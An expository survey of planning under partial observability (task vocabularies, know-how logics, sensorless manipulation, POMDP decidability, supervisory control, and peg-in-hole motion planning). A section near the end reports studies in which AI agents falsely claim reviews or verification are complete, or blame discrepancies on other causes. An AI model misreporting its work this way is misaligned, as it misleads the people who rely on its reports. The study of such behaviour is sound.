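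The task "localize yourself" shows why a designer might want the information-state vocabulary. A robot is localized when exactly one cell is consistent with its history. In the state vocabulary, "exactly one cell" is always true, because the robot is always in one cell. Suppose a robot is in cell 1 of the four-cell corridor, with the perfect sensor and no knowledge of where it is. If it stays put, it reads "end" every time and its information state remains {1, 4}. If it pushes left against the wall instead, its information state becomes {1, 2, 3}, and the reading "end" reduces that to {1}. The robot stays in cell 1 in both cases but localizes itself only if it pushes, so no formula about states can express the task.

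In that corridor each move has only one possible result, so a localized robot stays localized. Suppose instead that the robot's wheels sometimes slip, leaving it where it was, and its only sensor detects a beacon in cell 1. As the robot moves away from the beacon, it soon loses track of its position. A designer then has to choose among three tasks:

- "Eventually localized" requires the robot to find its position once, after which it may get lost for good.
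- "Always eventually localized" allows it to patrol the corridor, as long as it keeps returning to the beacon or finding its position in some other way.
- "Eventually always localized" requires it to stop getting lost, for instance by parking at the beacon.

With an imperfect light detector, what the robot knows can also differ from what is true. Suppose a robot is in a room that is either lit or dark for the whole run, and its detector sometimes misses the light but never reports light in a dark room. The goal "Detect the light" is posable in actions and observations. It is also posable in information states, because only a detection rules out the dark room. But it is not posable in states, because the robot could spend the whole run in a lit room without detecting the light. Sakçak and colleagues use the same argument for a task of this kind, noting that the states in a successful trace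 where the required reading occurs once could also have produced a different reading.

### Knowledge as a goal

*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) replaces the states, actions and goals of ordinary planning with versions that describe what agents know, so a goal can be a formula about knowledge. Such a goal applies to the situation at the end of the plan, but some conditions must hold throughout. *What you get is what you see* (2019) gives the examples of an agent that has to see an object the whole time and a target that has to cross an area without any agent seeing it. It checks the condition in every state of the plan and rejects the plan if the condition ever fails.

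*Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (2013) also allows goals that require the agent not to know a certain fact. Such a goal would be odd for an agent on its own, but it makes sense when others can see everything the agent observes, because the agent can then keep a fact from them only by not learning it.

More often, an agent needs knowledge as a means to another goal, and needs only enough to choose its next action. *Planning for Contingencies* describes a planning program that treats such knowledge as a precondition for making a decision. In one example, the goal is for a tossed coin to lie flat. The coin may land heads, tails or on its edge. The plan includes checking whether the coin is on its edge and tipping it over if so, but does not require telling heads from tails.

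An agent can sometimes come to know a fact by changing it. The robot in the ten-cell corridor can move left nine times and know, without any sensor, that it is at the left end, but it still won't know where it started. If the designer wants the robot to find out its starting cell, the state has to include both that cell and the current one. "Know the starting cell" is then a condition on the information state, and moving to the left end does not satisfy it.

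### Which combinations are possible

Sakçak and colleagues ask which combinations of the three vocabularies can each express some task as a temporal logic formula. They leave out the case in which none of them can, although such tasks exist. One is "the sensor gives a wrong reading at least once", for the four-cell corridor with the sensor that is right 90% of the time. An outside observer would need to compare the readings with the states to tell whether it had happened. For the other seven combinations, they give these answers:

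| States | Actions and observations | Information states | Their answer | Example or reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | impossible | the history determines the information states |
| no | yes | no | possible | get a negative distance reading |
| no | yes | yes | possible | detect the light |
| yes | no | no | possible | visit cell 1 with no sensor |
| yes | no | yes | impossible | the history determines the information states |
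| yes | yes | no | impossible | Lemma 6 |
| yes | yes | yes | possible | visit cell 1 with a goal detector |

The four "possible" answers follow from examples like those above. Two of the "impossible" answers rest on an argument about histories. Traces with the same history also have the same information states, so if the information states separate successes from failures, the history must too. This argument is sound for posability, but it does not guarantee that a formula exists. The remaining "impossible" answer depends on Lemma 6, which falsely states that any task posable both in states and in actions and observations is also posable in information states.

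### A counterexample to Lemma 6

An agent with no sensor acts in an environment with two states, A and B, and two actions, "swap" and "stay". It does not know which state it starts in. Its task is to change the state at the first step.

The task can be posed in terms of states, because success means that x₁ and x₂ differ. It can also be posed in terms of actions and observations, because success means that the first action is "swap". It cannot be posed in terms of information states, because the information state starts as {A, B} and neither action changes it, so all traces, successful or not, have the same sequence of information states.

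The published proof sketch assumes that some success w and some failure v have the same information states. It then combines the states from w with the actions and readings from v. The sketch treats this hybrid as a possible trace on the grounds that it has the same information states as w and v. The hybrid would then be a success according to its states and a failure according to its actions and readings, which is a contradiction.

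That step fails here when w begins with A, "swap", B and v begins with A, "stay", A. The hybrid then begins with A, "stay", B, which cannot happen. If the information states match, each state in the hybrid is consistent with the history up to that moment, but the actions may not lead from each state to the next.

A weaker version of the lemma holds if the vocabulary keeps the actions as well as the information states, and each reading depends only on the latest action and the state it leads to. Then w and v have the same actions, so the states in the hybrid follow from one another. The readings are possible too, because a reading removes from the information state any state in which it could not occur. The condition on the sensor is necessary. If a single action sometimes swaps A and B and sometimes does not, and a sensor reports only whether the state changed, the information state is again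 always {A, B}.

The designer could also add the starting state to the description of the present state. After "swap", the agent would know that it had gone either from A to B or from B to A. After "stay", it would know that it was still where it started. The two actions would then produce different information states.

The error matters for a robot that keeps only its information state to save memory. The robot can still do the task by choosing "swap", but it cannot report afterwards whether it did. rankdblp's list of O'Kane's publications, *Jason M. O'Kane*, runs into 2026 and includes no later paper by all three authors that might have corrected the lemma.

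### Tasks that no formula captures

Some tasks can be posed in a vocabulary even though no temporal logic formula in that vocabulary expresses them. The same two-state environment is an example if the agent knows that it starts in A. If the task is to end up in B for good, the formula in terms of states is "eventually always B". The same formula works for information states, because the agent always knows which state it is in.

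The agent succeeds if its actions include an odd number of swaps in total and it then stays put forever. The history determines whether this happens, so the task can be stated in terms of actions and observations. But temporal logic of this kind cannot, in general, distinguish odd numbers from even ones. For any formula about the actions, there is some number of swaps beyond which adding one more before staying put does not change whether the formula is true. Therefore, no formula about actions can express the task.

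This contradicts another claim in the paper: if a task can be stated in terms of actions and observations, and a formula over states or information states expresses it, then a formula over actions and observations does too. According to the proof sketch for states, combining the environment with an automaton that checks the original formula gives a result that can count only if that automaton already counts. But in this example, the counting comes from the environment, which alternates between A and B with each swap.

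The combination "yes, no, yes" in the table is therefore possible for formulas. So is "no, no, yes", if the agent must both end up in B for good and detect the light with the imperfect detector. Since Lemma 6 no longer applies either, all seven combinations are possible for formulas, while only those two are impossible for posability. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, also proves that some tasks cannot be captured by any reward that depends only on the current step. A designer who needs to distinguish odd from even can specify the task with a finite automaton instead of a formula, since an automaton can switch between two internal states each time the agent swaps.

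## When one plan works for every state the agent might be in

An agent may have no plan that is sure to work, even if in each state it could be in, some action would achieve its goal. Robert Moore's *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (1980) discusses the example of a locked safe. Suppose the safe has 1,000 possible combinations and the agent does not know the right one. There are then 1,000 possible states, and a different combination opens the safe in each, so no single combination is sure to work. If all the combinations are equally likely, an agent with one try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening the safe.

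Two statements about the safe differ only in the order of their parts:

- For every state, there is an action that opens the safe (∀s ∃a).
- There is an action that opens the safe in every state (∃a ∀s).

An agent cannot fit its choice to a state it cannot identify, so to be sure of success it needs one action or policy that works in every state it might be in.

### Knowing which action to take

Moore argued that an agent can achieve a goal by a single action only if it knows which action to take and knows that the action will achieve the goal. Most planning programs of the 1970s required only that the agent be physically able to perform some action that led to the goal. Moore objected that almost anyone is physically able to dial the right combination of a safe. An agent may know that "dialling the combination of the safe" would open it without knowing which numbers to dial.

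To carry out a plan with several steps, an agent must know what to do first and know that it will know what to do at each later step. An agent with the combination on a piece of paper can therefore open the safe even if it has not read the paper. "Read the paper, then dial the numbers on it" is a single policy that works in all 1,000 states, although the agent dials different numbers in each.

Without the paper, an agent with unlimited tries can dial the combinations in order and stop when the safe opens. This policy also works in every state, and takes at most 1,000 tries and 500.5 on average. It works because a wrong combination leaves a locked safe locked, dialling does not change the combination, and the agent learns after each try whether the safe is open. Moore's axioms for dialling include all three facts.

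The agent's chance of success depends on all of these facts. If the lock jams after three wrong tries, the chance is 3 in 1,000. If the lock picks a new combination at random after every failure, 1,000 tries have a 63% chance of opening it, and no number of tries guarantees success.

An agent can sometimes be certain of reaching its goal without feedback. Under Moore's axioms, an open safe stays open whatever the agent dials next, so an agent that could not tell whether the safe was open could dial all 1,000 combinations and be certain that it was open at the end. Feedback would only save it some tries. But if dialling a wrong combination locked the safe again, dialling them all would leave it open only if the last combination was the right one, so the agent would need feedback to stop in time.

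### Know-how and uniform strategies

Logicians study the same distinction with formal languages for describing what agents can bring about. The best known is alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman. According to *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026), the first version of ATL with knowledge only added statements about knowledge to the existing logic, without accounting for whether agents knew enough to carry out their strategies.

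Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, separate three claims that such a logic can run together. Their agent comes to a fork where one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, and it does not know which is which. It has a strategy for reaching prosperity, and it knows that it has one, but it does not know how to reach prosperity. Other versions of the fork give other combinations:

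| Situation at the fork | Has a strategy | Knows that it has one | Knows how |
|---|---|---|---|
| One road leads to prosperity, and the agent does not know which | yes | yes | no |
| The left road leads to prosperity in every state the agent considers possible | yes | yes | yes |
| The left road leads to prosperity, but for all the agent knows both lead to death | yes | no | no |

An agent can know that it has a strategy if some choice succeeds in each state it cannot distinguish from the actual one, even if the choice differs between states. To know how to succeed, it needs a single choice that works in all of them. The agent in the middle row may be unable to tell which state it is in, but it doesn't need to, because turning left works in every state it might be in.

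A strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same choice in states that the agent cannot tell apart. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) describes memoryless uniform strategies as a standard choice for reasoning about agents with imperfect information, and one used in practical verification tools. But *Representing Strategies* (2016) points out that having a uniform strategy is not enough for know-how. "Always turn left" is a uniform strategy, and it succeeds if the left road happens to lead to the goal. A logic that checks only the actual state would therefore count a lucky guess as an ability. *Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari and Herzig, 2017) avoids this by requiring a uniform strategy that the agent knows will achieve the goal.

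### Plans that need no sensor

The robot without a sensor in the ten-cell corridor can reach cell 1 from any start by moving left nine times. Its information state is {1, …, 10} at first. The first move takes it one cell left, unless it is already in cell 1, where the wall stops it, so the information state becomes {1, …, 9}. Each further move removes the highest remaining cell until the information state is {1}.

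The plan works only because of the wall. If the ten cells formed a ring, each move would take different positions to different cells, so the information state would always contain all ten, and no fixed list of moves could guarantee that the robot ended in cell 1. Without readings, an agent can narrow down its state only through actions that take different states to the same state. Such merging prevented Edward Moore's experiments from identifying a machine's starting state, but it helps an agent that only needs to control where it ends up.

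Erdmann and Mason (1988), in *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, applied the idea to physical objects. They dropped a flat object into a tray in a random orientation and tilted the tray with a robot arm. The object slid into and along walls and into corners, and some of these movements reduced the number of orientations it could be in. A planning program used a simple model of sliding to search for a sequence of tilts that left only one possible orientation. Such sequences exist for some objects but not all.

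Erdmann and Mason observed that mechanics can remove the need for decisions that a robot would otherwise make using a sensor. A robot with a camera might check which way an object is facing and turn it only if necessary. A wall can have the same effect, because it turns an object that hits it at one angle but not at another. Robots have oriented parts this way, including an Allen wrench, an L-shaped tool that ends up in the same orientation however it starts, as LaValle (2020) describes in *Nonprehensile Manipulation*. In *Gaining Information Without Sensors*, another section of the same textbook, six tilts of a tray bring a ball to a chosen place in it from any starting point.

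The guarantee holds only if the model is right. Erdmann and Mason report that in their physical trials, "sometimes the programs work". Planning the tilts carefully may not always be necessary. *Sensorless Pose Determination using Randomized Action Sequences* (2018) extends their work by using random tilts instead, which can also reduce uncertainty about an object's position and orientation.

Unreliable movement weakens the guarantee even when the model includes the chance of failure. Suppose each move in the ten-cell corridor fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the robot where it was. A robot starting in cell 10 has a 0.9⁹, or about 39%, chance of reaching cell 1 in nine moves left, and a 99.97% chance in fifteen. If it keeps moving left, it will eventually get there with probability 1, but no fixed number of moves is certain to be enough because they could all fail.

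### What memory and chance add

The agent that has to stop in cell 3 of the four-cell corridor needs memory, but in some problems random choice can replace it. Cifuentes (2026) gives a three-state example in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. States 1 and 2 produce the same reading. The agent starts in state 1 and must use both of its actions, a and b, to reach its goal, state 3. A fixed rule without memory assigns one action to the shared reading, so the agent repeats that action forever and never reaches the goal. If it chooses between a and b at random each time, it reaches the goal with probability 1, still without memory.

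Suppose action *a* leads from state 1 to state 2, action *b* leads from state 2 to state 3, and the other action in each state changes nothing. The random policy then takes four steps on average, and has about a 1% chance of needing more than ten. An agent that can remember whether it has already taken action *a* always succeeds in two steps, by taking *a* and then *b*.

Random choice can make up for missing memory here, and with the safe that allows unlimited tries, because a wrong action only wastes time. An agent that forgets which combinations it has dialled can dial at random, but it needs 1,000 tries on average instead of about 500, and there is a 37% chance that the safe is still locked after 1,000 tries. At the fork, a wrong turn is fatal, so tossing a coin gives the agent only an even chance of survival.

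Memory can help an agent choose a road at the fork. Naumov and Tao add an earlier step in which the agent chooses which of two identical-looking forks to visit. At one fork the left road leads to prosperity, and at the other the right road does. An agent that remembers which fork it chose knows which road to take. If it forgets, it knows that one of the roads leads to prosperity but not which one.

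How much memory an agent needs depends on how reliably it has to succeed. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) shows that an agent that needs only some chance of reaching a goal can choose all its actions at random and remember nothing, because it has some chance of following any path that leads there. But to reach a goal with probability 1, or to avoid a disaster with probability 1, the agent may need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, even if it can also make random choices.

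One construction for avoiding a disaster puts the agent on one of several circular tracks, without telling it which. With three tracks, the lengths are 2, 3 and 5 positions. Each track has its own button, which is fatal only at that track's last position. There is also a reset button, which is fatal everywhere except at the last position of a track. The agent has to press a button at every step. At step 4 it could be at the end of the track of length 2, but it can safely press the button for either of the other tracks. At step 30 it is at the end of its track whichever one it is on, so any of the track buttons might be fatal and only the reset button is safe.

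The agent therefore has to count to 30. With tracks for the first ten prime numbers, there are only 129 positions, but the agent has to count to 6,469,693,230. Each ordinary press has a 50% chance of returning the agent to a visible starting point, where it begins again on a random track, so long counts are extremely rare. But the number of attempts is unlimited, so an agent with too little memory will eventually press a fatal button with probability 1.

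### Supervisors and unseen faults

In supervisory control, Lin and Wonham published a theorem in 1988 about supervisors with limited observation. As Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013) state it in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, such a supervisor can produce exactly the specified behaviour, without getting the plant stuck before it completes a task, if and only if the specification is both controllable and observable.

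A specification is controllable if events the supervisor cannot block never turn a permitted sequence into a forbidden one. It is observable if, whenever two permitted sequences look the same to the supervisor and an event σ could happen after either, the specification permits σ after both or neither. Schmidt's lecture notes, *Supervision Under Partial Observation*, explain that otherwise the supervisor would have to both allow and block σ after the same observations. A similar condition applies to which sequences count as complete.

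Suppose a pump may develop a fault before it starts. The supervisor can neither see nor prevent the fault, but it can allow or block the start. The specification is that the pump may start if it is sound but not if it is faulty. This is controllable, because the supervisor can block every forbidden start. But it is not observable, because the supervisor has seen nothing in either case and would have to allow the start in one and block it in the other, so no supervisor can enforce it.

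The supervisor could enforce the stricter rule that the pump never starts. The designer could also add a pressure test before the start, with a result the supervisor can observe. The supervisor could then distinguish the two cases and enforce the original specification. If the pump started automatically, the test would not help, because the supervisor would detect the fault but could not block the start.

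The pump example also shows that two observable specifications can combine into one that is not observable. In this version, the opening of a drain valve replaces the fault. The supervisor can block the valve from opening but cannot see whether it has opened, and the pump must not start once it has. The supervisor can block the valve and allow the pump, or do the reverse. It cannot allow both, because it would not know whether the valve had opened when deciding whether to allow the pump, so there is no single least restrictive supervisor.

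Cai and colleagues address this with a stricter condition, relative observability, which compares sequences that look alike across a fixed, wider set. That set can include sequences the supervisor would prevent. Every specification has a largest part that meets this condition. If the wider set consists of everything the valve specification permits, that part allows the valve to open but never allows the pump to start. The designer gets a unique answer but loses the option of running the pump.

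### What an algorithm can decide

The examples so far are small enough to work out by hand. For larger POMDPs a designer would need an algorithm, and whether one exists depends on the exact question. The answers below apply to POMDPs with finitely many states, actions and observations. They come from Chatterjee and colleagues, from *Revealing POMDPs* (2025), and from the survey of earlier work in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026).

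| Can some policy reach the goal… | Can an algorithm always answer? |
|---|---|
| with a probability above zero? | yes, by searching for a path |
| with probability 1? | yes, but it may take exponential time |
| within a fixed number of steps, with at least a given probability? | yes, but it may be slow |
| with a probability as close to 1 as we like? | no |
| eventually, with at least a given probability? | no |

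An algorithm can decide whether the agent can succeed with probability 1 by considering only which events are possible, not their exact probabilities. It can therefore work with information states, and a POMDP with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 of them. The algorithm discards any information state that includes a state from which no sequence of actions can reach the goal. It then rules out every action that could lead to a discarded information state, discards any information state from which the goal can no longer be reached, and repeats until there is nothing more to discard.

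From any information state that remains, the agent can choose at random among the actions that the algorithm has not ruled out. Whatever the true state, this gives it at least a fixed chance ε of reaching the goal within a certain number of steps. If it fails, it can try again, and the chance of failing k times in a row is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows. At the fork, the algorithm rules out both roads because either could lead to death. When the agent has unlimited tries at opening the safe, the algorithm rules out nothing, because the agent can try again after every failure.

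Chatterjee and colleagues prove that any algorithm for this problem needs exponential time in the worst case. A POMDP with 50 states can have about 10¹⁵ information states.

An agent can sometimes bring its chance of survival as close to 100% as we like without being able to reach it. Suppose the fork has a sign that the agent can read as often as it wants, and each reading is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. If both roads are equally likely to be the good one, the agent can be 98.8% sure after two readings that agree and 99.9% sure after three. But it has to choose a road eventually, and however many readings it has taken by then, it could still be wrong.

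No algorithm can decide in every case whether an agent can eventually reach its goal with at least a given probability. A stronger result, which Fijalkow and colleagues trace to Condon and Lipton (1989), is that no algorithm can always determine whether the best achievable probability is above 2/3 or below 1/3, even when it is known to be one or the other. It follows that no algorithm can always approximate this probability closely.

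The proof turns a computer program into a POMDP in which the agent can do well only if the program eventually halts. The agent's actions are symbols, and it uses them to write out a record of the program's run, over and over. It has no sensor, so its policy amounts to a fixed string of symbols. A checker in the environment takes the agent to the goal if the record passes certain random tests.

The checker has finitely many states, so it cannot store the arbitrarily large numbers that may appear in the record. But it can compare them by tossing coins. Suppose the record contains two numbers that should be equal, written as blocks of n and m marks. In one test, the checker picks one of the blocks at random and tosses two coins for each mark in it. In another, it tosses one coin for each mark in both blocks. The probabilities that all the coins land heads are, respectively,

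(4⁻ⁿ + 4⁻ᵐ)/2 and 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁾.

These are equal if n = m, and otherwise the first is at least 25% larger. For example, with blocks of 3 and 3 marks, both are 8/512, but with blocks of 3 and 4 marks, they are 5/512 and 4/512. The checker needs to remember only whether every coin so far has landed heads.

Such results are rare, but the agent can repeat the record as often as necessary, and tossing more coins per mark widens the difference. The checker can therefore pass true records and reject false ones with high probability. If the program halts, the agent can write a true record of the halting run and reach the goal with probability above 2/3. If the program never halts, every record of a halting run is false, and the agent's chance stays below 1/3 whatever it writes. An algorithm that could tell these cases apart could decide whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

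Algorithms still exist for some narrower classes of problem. Fijalkow and colleagues show how to approximate the best achievable probability to any precision in POMDPs where an agent that knows the current state can always work out the next one from its action and the following reading. The fork with the unreliable sign and the four-cell corridor with the 90%-accurate sensor both belong to this class. If the robot's wheels can slip without the sensor showing it, the corridor no longer qualifies, because a robot that knows its cell can lose track of it after one move.

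## Reaching a goal and knowing that it has been reached

An agent can be guaranteed to achieve a goal and still be unable to tell when it has. A goal is reachable if some policy guarantees that the agent will achieve it, and recognizable if the agent can establish from its history that it has done so. Roboticists made this distinction exact in the early 1980s, while looking for ways to program robots to fit parts together. Their standard example was a robot inserting a peg into a slightly wider hole, with sensors that may be too coarse to show whether the peg is in.

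### A peg that is in the hole without the robot knowing

In the simplest version, the peg stays upright and moves only up, down, left and right. The robot can then treat the peg as a single point if it subtracts the peg's width from the hole's. If the hole is 2 millimetres wider than the peg and 5 millimetres deep, the point has to reach the bottom of a slot 2 millimetres wide and of the same depth, cut into a level surface.

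The robot has to cope with friction and two kinds of error:

- The peg's direction of movement can be wrong by up to 15 degrees.
- The peg sticks if it pushes against a surface within 15 degrees of head-on, and otherwise slides along it.
- The position sensor can be wrong by up to 3 millimetres.

The two angles come from *Automatic Planning of Fine Motions* (Mason, 1983). The robot also has a force sensor, which detects contact and the slope of the surface. The bottom of the slot and the surface around it are both level, so the sensor gives the same reading on each.

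When the robot moves the peg straight down, the peg is sure to enter the slot only if it starts inside a triangle about 3.7 millimetres tall whose base is the slot's mouth. From anywhere else above the surface, a 15-degree error could make it land beside the slot and stick. Once in the slot, it slides down any wall it touches, because it meets the walls at a shallow angle.

A peg that starts 1 millimetre above the middle of the slot is inside the triangle, so it must reach the bottom. But the robot knows the starting position only from its position reading, and the same reading could come from a peg 2 millimetres further right and 5 millimetres higher. The two starting points are about 5.4 millimetres apart, so a reading halfway between them is within 3 millimetres of both. If both pegs move straight down, they stay the same distance apart and touch a level surface at the same moment, one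 at the bottom of the slot and the other on the surface beside it. The sensors can give identical readings throughout, so a better memory or a clock would not help the robot tell which surface the peg has reached.

Erdmann (1984), in *On Motion Planning with Uncertainty*, points out that even a robot that knew its peg was stuck on the surface might not know which side of the hole the peg was on, and so which way to move it.

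### Preimages

In *Automatic Synthesis of Fine-Motion Strategies for Robots*, Lozano-Pérez, Mason and Taylor (1984) proposed a formal method for planning motions despite such errors. Each motion command consists of a direction and a stopping rule. For a given command, a preimage of a goal is a set of starting points from which the motion is sure to reach the goal and the stopping rule is sure to halt it there.

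In Mason's version, the stopping rule starts with every path consistent with the command and the robot's known starting region. It discards paths that conflict with the sensor readings and halts the motion once all the remaining paths are inside the goal, which means that the information state lies wholly inside the goal.

The triangle above the slot is a preimage for the downward motion. A robot that knows its peg starts there can wait until the peg stops moving, because the peg can stop only at the bottom. The robot in the example cannot use this rule, because it does not know whether the peg started inside the triangle.

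Moving down and to the left at 45 degrees gives a much larger preimage. Even with a 15-degree error, the peg meets the level surface at least 30 degrees from head-on, so it slides left. If it lands to the right of the slot, it slides to the edge, drops in, slides down the left wall and stops in the bottom left corner. The preimage is the slot and an endless wedge to its right, bounded above by a line that rises at 30 degrees from the slot's left edge. A peg that started above that line could pass over the slot. From anywhere in the preimage, the corner is the only place the peg can stop, so the robot can recognize success without knowing its position accurately.

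The robot still has to detect that the peg has stopped. Latombe, Lazanas and Shekhar (1989), in *Robot Motion Planning with Uncertainty in Control and Sensing*, do this by comparing two position readings. They leave enough time between the readings for a moving robot to travel 15 millimetres, which is five times the position error in this example. The readings differ by at least 9 millimetres if the peg has moved that far in a straight line, and by at most 6 millimetres if it has not moved.

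### Planning backward from the goal

The wedge may not include every point where the peg could be. The planner can then treat the wedge and the slot together as a new goal and look for a motion that is sure to end there.

The robot can first move down and to the right at 45 degrees, wherever the peg starts. A peg that lands to the left of the slot slides into it, and a peg that lands to the right slides further right. The robot continues until the peg must have done one or the other from every starting point it considers possible. The peg is then either in the slot or on the surface to the right of it, so the robot can switch to moving down and to the left. The peg now ends up in the same corner in both of the cases that the robot could not tell apart earlier, so the robot knows that the peg is there.

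The general procedure starts with the goal G and finds a preimage P₁ of G, then a preimage P₂ of P₁, and so on. It stops when some Pₙ contains every point where the robot might start. The robot then carries out the motions in reverse order, beginning with the one for Pₙ. Mason proved that such a planner finds a plan whenever one exists with a bounded number of motions, assuming it can compute the preimages.

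The resulting plans can include steps that a robot with perfect sensors would not need. In one of Erdmann's examples, a robot has to move an object to a point 1 metre above another object, without knowing exactly where it starts. No single motion is sure to succeed, but the robot can first bring the two objects into contact and then move up 1 metre.

A plan can also depend on the robot recognizing which of several subgoals it has reached. Mason describes a robot with no position sensor that has to reach the flat top of a hill. It can move down until it touches the ground, then move up to the left, move up to the right, or stay put, depending on the slope it senses. A planner that considers only one subgoal at a time cannot find this plan, because it cannot predict which part of the hill the robot will touch.

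### Separating the two problems

Preimages are hard to compute because the stopping rule depends on where the robot might have started, and the set of suitable starting points depends on the stopping rule. Erdmann showed that no algorithm can compute them in general, although the cases that make this impossible rarely arise in practice.

Erdmann's solution was to first find the starting points from which a motion is sure to reach the goal, whether or not the robot can tell that it has. This set of points is called a backprojection. To find it in a flat world, an algorithm identifies the corners and edges where the robot might get stuck. It then draws lines backward from each one, along the most extreme directions that the motion error allows. These lines and the surfaces that the robot can slide along form the boundary of the backprojection. In the peg example, two such lines form the sides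 of the triangle. LaValle (2020), in *Backprojections*, calls this a strong backprojection, as opposed to a weak one, which contains every point from which the motion might reach the goal.

So that the robot can also recognize success, the planner replaces the goal with a part of it that the robot can recognize whatever path it took, then computes the backprojection of that part. Latombe and colleagues call one such part the kernel of the goal. The kernel contains the points where every possible sensor reading could come only from inside the goal.

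The kernel can be much smaller than the goal. Suppose the goal is a square 14 millimetres wide on an open floor, and the position error is again 3 millimetres. Two points less than 6 millimetres apart can produce the same reading, so the kernel leaves out everything within 6 millimetres of the edge, and the planner has to aim for a square only 2 millimetres wide. For the peg moving straight down, the kernel is empty, because every point at the bottom of the slot is less than 6 millimetres from a place where the peg could be stuck on the surface. If the slot were more than 6 millimetres deep, the kernel would be the whole bottom.

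Latombe and colleagues therefore combine this method with another, which backprojects from surfaces where the robot is sure to stick and treats stopping as the sign of success. For the downward motion, this recovers the whole triangle. They prefer large preimages because a small one is less likely to contain the robot's starting region. A small preimage is also harder for the previous motion to reach, so the plan may need more steps.

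### What a stopping rule can infer from itself

Shekhar and Latombe (1991), in *On goal recognizability in motion planning with uncertainty*, found that a robot can recognize success more often if its stopping rule also takes account of the region where the motion started and of the rule itself.

An example shows why the second fact helps. A robot starts somewhere to the left of a strip of floor, moves right, and has to stop on the strip. It can stop instantly, but its position readings may be wrong by up to 3 millimetres.

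A cautious rule is to stop when every position within 3 millimetres of the reading is on the strip. If the strip is 10 millimetres wide, the robot stops at any reading between 3 and 7 millimetres from the left edge. However, it may never get such a reading. The readings could stay below 3 until the robot reaches the middle of the strip, then jump from 2.5 to 7.5 and stay above 7, so the robot could cross the whole strip without stopping. The rule guarantees success only if the strip is at least 12 millimetres wide.

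A better rule is to stop at the first reading of 3 or more. Such a reading means the robot has reached the strip. The robot also cannot be more than 6 millimetres past the left edge, because every reading beyond that point is at least 3 and it would already have stopped. A strip 6 millimetres wide is therefore enough. The rule depends on the known starting region. If the robot might have started to the right of the strip, a reading of 3 or more would not show that it was in the strip.

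No rule can guarantee success on a narrower strip if the starting point is uncertain by 6 millimetres or more. Two robots could then be further apart than the width of the strip and still get the same readings all the way across. Any rule would stop them at the same moment, with at least one of them off the strip. Each robot will cross the strip without ever being able to tell for certain that it is there.

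Latombe and colleagues worked through a similar example in two dimensions, with errors in direction as well as position. When they took account of the starting region, the preimage became larger, and when they also took account of the stopping rule, it became substantially larger still. They did not find a general method, because the preimage and the stopping rule are then each defined partly in terms of themselves.

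### When recognition matters

Moving the peg straight down can lead to four different outcomes, depending on the depth of the slot and where the peg lands:

| Depth of slot | Where the peg stops | Can the robot tell? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 mm | at the bottom | yes | it can let go and start the next step |
| 7 mm | on the surface | yes | it can try again |
| 5 mm | at the bottom | not always | it may keep trying after it has succeeded |
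| 5 mm | on the surface | not always | it may let go too soon or falsely report success |

Recognition matters when the robot has to stop at the right moment, as on the strip, when its next step depends on whether the last one worked, or when someone else relies on its report. In these cases, a plan that might fail can still be useful if the robot is sure to detect the failure. Latombe and colleagues credit Donald with plans that guarantee the robot will either succeed or recognize that it has failed.

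An agent does not need to recognize success if it can safely continue with the same action and has nothing else to do. For example, the robot in the ten-cell corridor can keep moving left even though its moves sometimes fail. If its moves never failed, it could recognize success without a sensor by counting nine moves.

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) separately measured whether an agent reached its goal and whether it reported the result correctly. They had 20 AI models control a simulated household robot using only images from its camera, with no signal to confirm that an action had worked. Each model had 1,000 episodes and was supposed to end each one with a report on the result. Two of the models achieved the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. But the first both achieved it and reported it correctly in 37.1% of episodes, and the second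 in only 17.4%. The second model often ran out of steps before making a report. When Chen and colleagues added feedback on individual actions, the models generally achieved more goals, but only some of them reported their results more accurately.

### False reports of completion

Software agents sometimes report that a task is complete when their own history shows it is not. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* by asking twelve AI models to review collections of files. The five tasks included a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for one that refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

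They counted a file as opened if even one line found only in that file appeared in the agent's record of the run. By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. Another AI model then compared the agents' final reports with the list of files they had opened. Among the incomplete reviews, the results were:

- 52.8% explicitly claimed to be complete;
- 27.5% did not mention the gap;
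- 19.6% admitted it.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

The agents could open every file, and all the files for a task fitted within the amount of text that each model could take in at once, so limited access to the files does not explain these results. The agents could also have found the gaps by checking their record of which files they had opened. The experiment does not show whether they failed to check or knew about the gaps and misreported them. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that merely look complete, but they did not test this. They made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so the percentages do not apply to agents' work in general.

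Missing information mattered more in *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which examined 45 failed runs. Of these, 35 ended with a final report in which the agent stated that it had verified every requirement. But the agents could not see the grader's criterion, so they had to devise their own tests, and repeating an inadequate test would not have revealed the problem. In three of the runs, however, the agent did notice a discrepancy, but it blamed something other than its own work and stopped. The work then failed the grader's test on that same point.

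## How far a sensor limits success at a goal

If no affordable sensor can guarantee success, a designer may still want to know how likely success can be. At the fork with a sign that is right 90% of the time, the best policy is easy to find. If both roads are equally likely to be the good one and the agent can read the sign only once, it does best by following the sign, and it survives with probability 0.9. In larger problems the best policy may be too hard to find, so researchers look for limits that hold for every policy, however much memory or computing power the agent has. *Finite Reliability Representations* (2026), for example, proves that sensor noise can hold an agent below ideal performance even if it has unlimited capacity to represent its beliefs.

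### When one sensor is better for every goal
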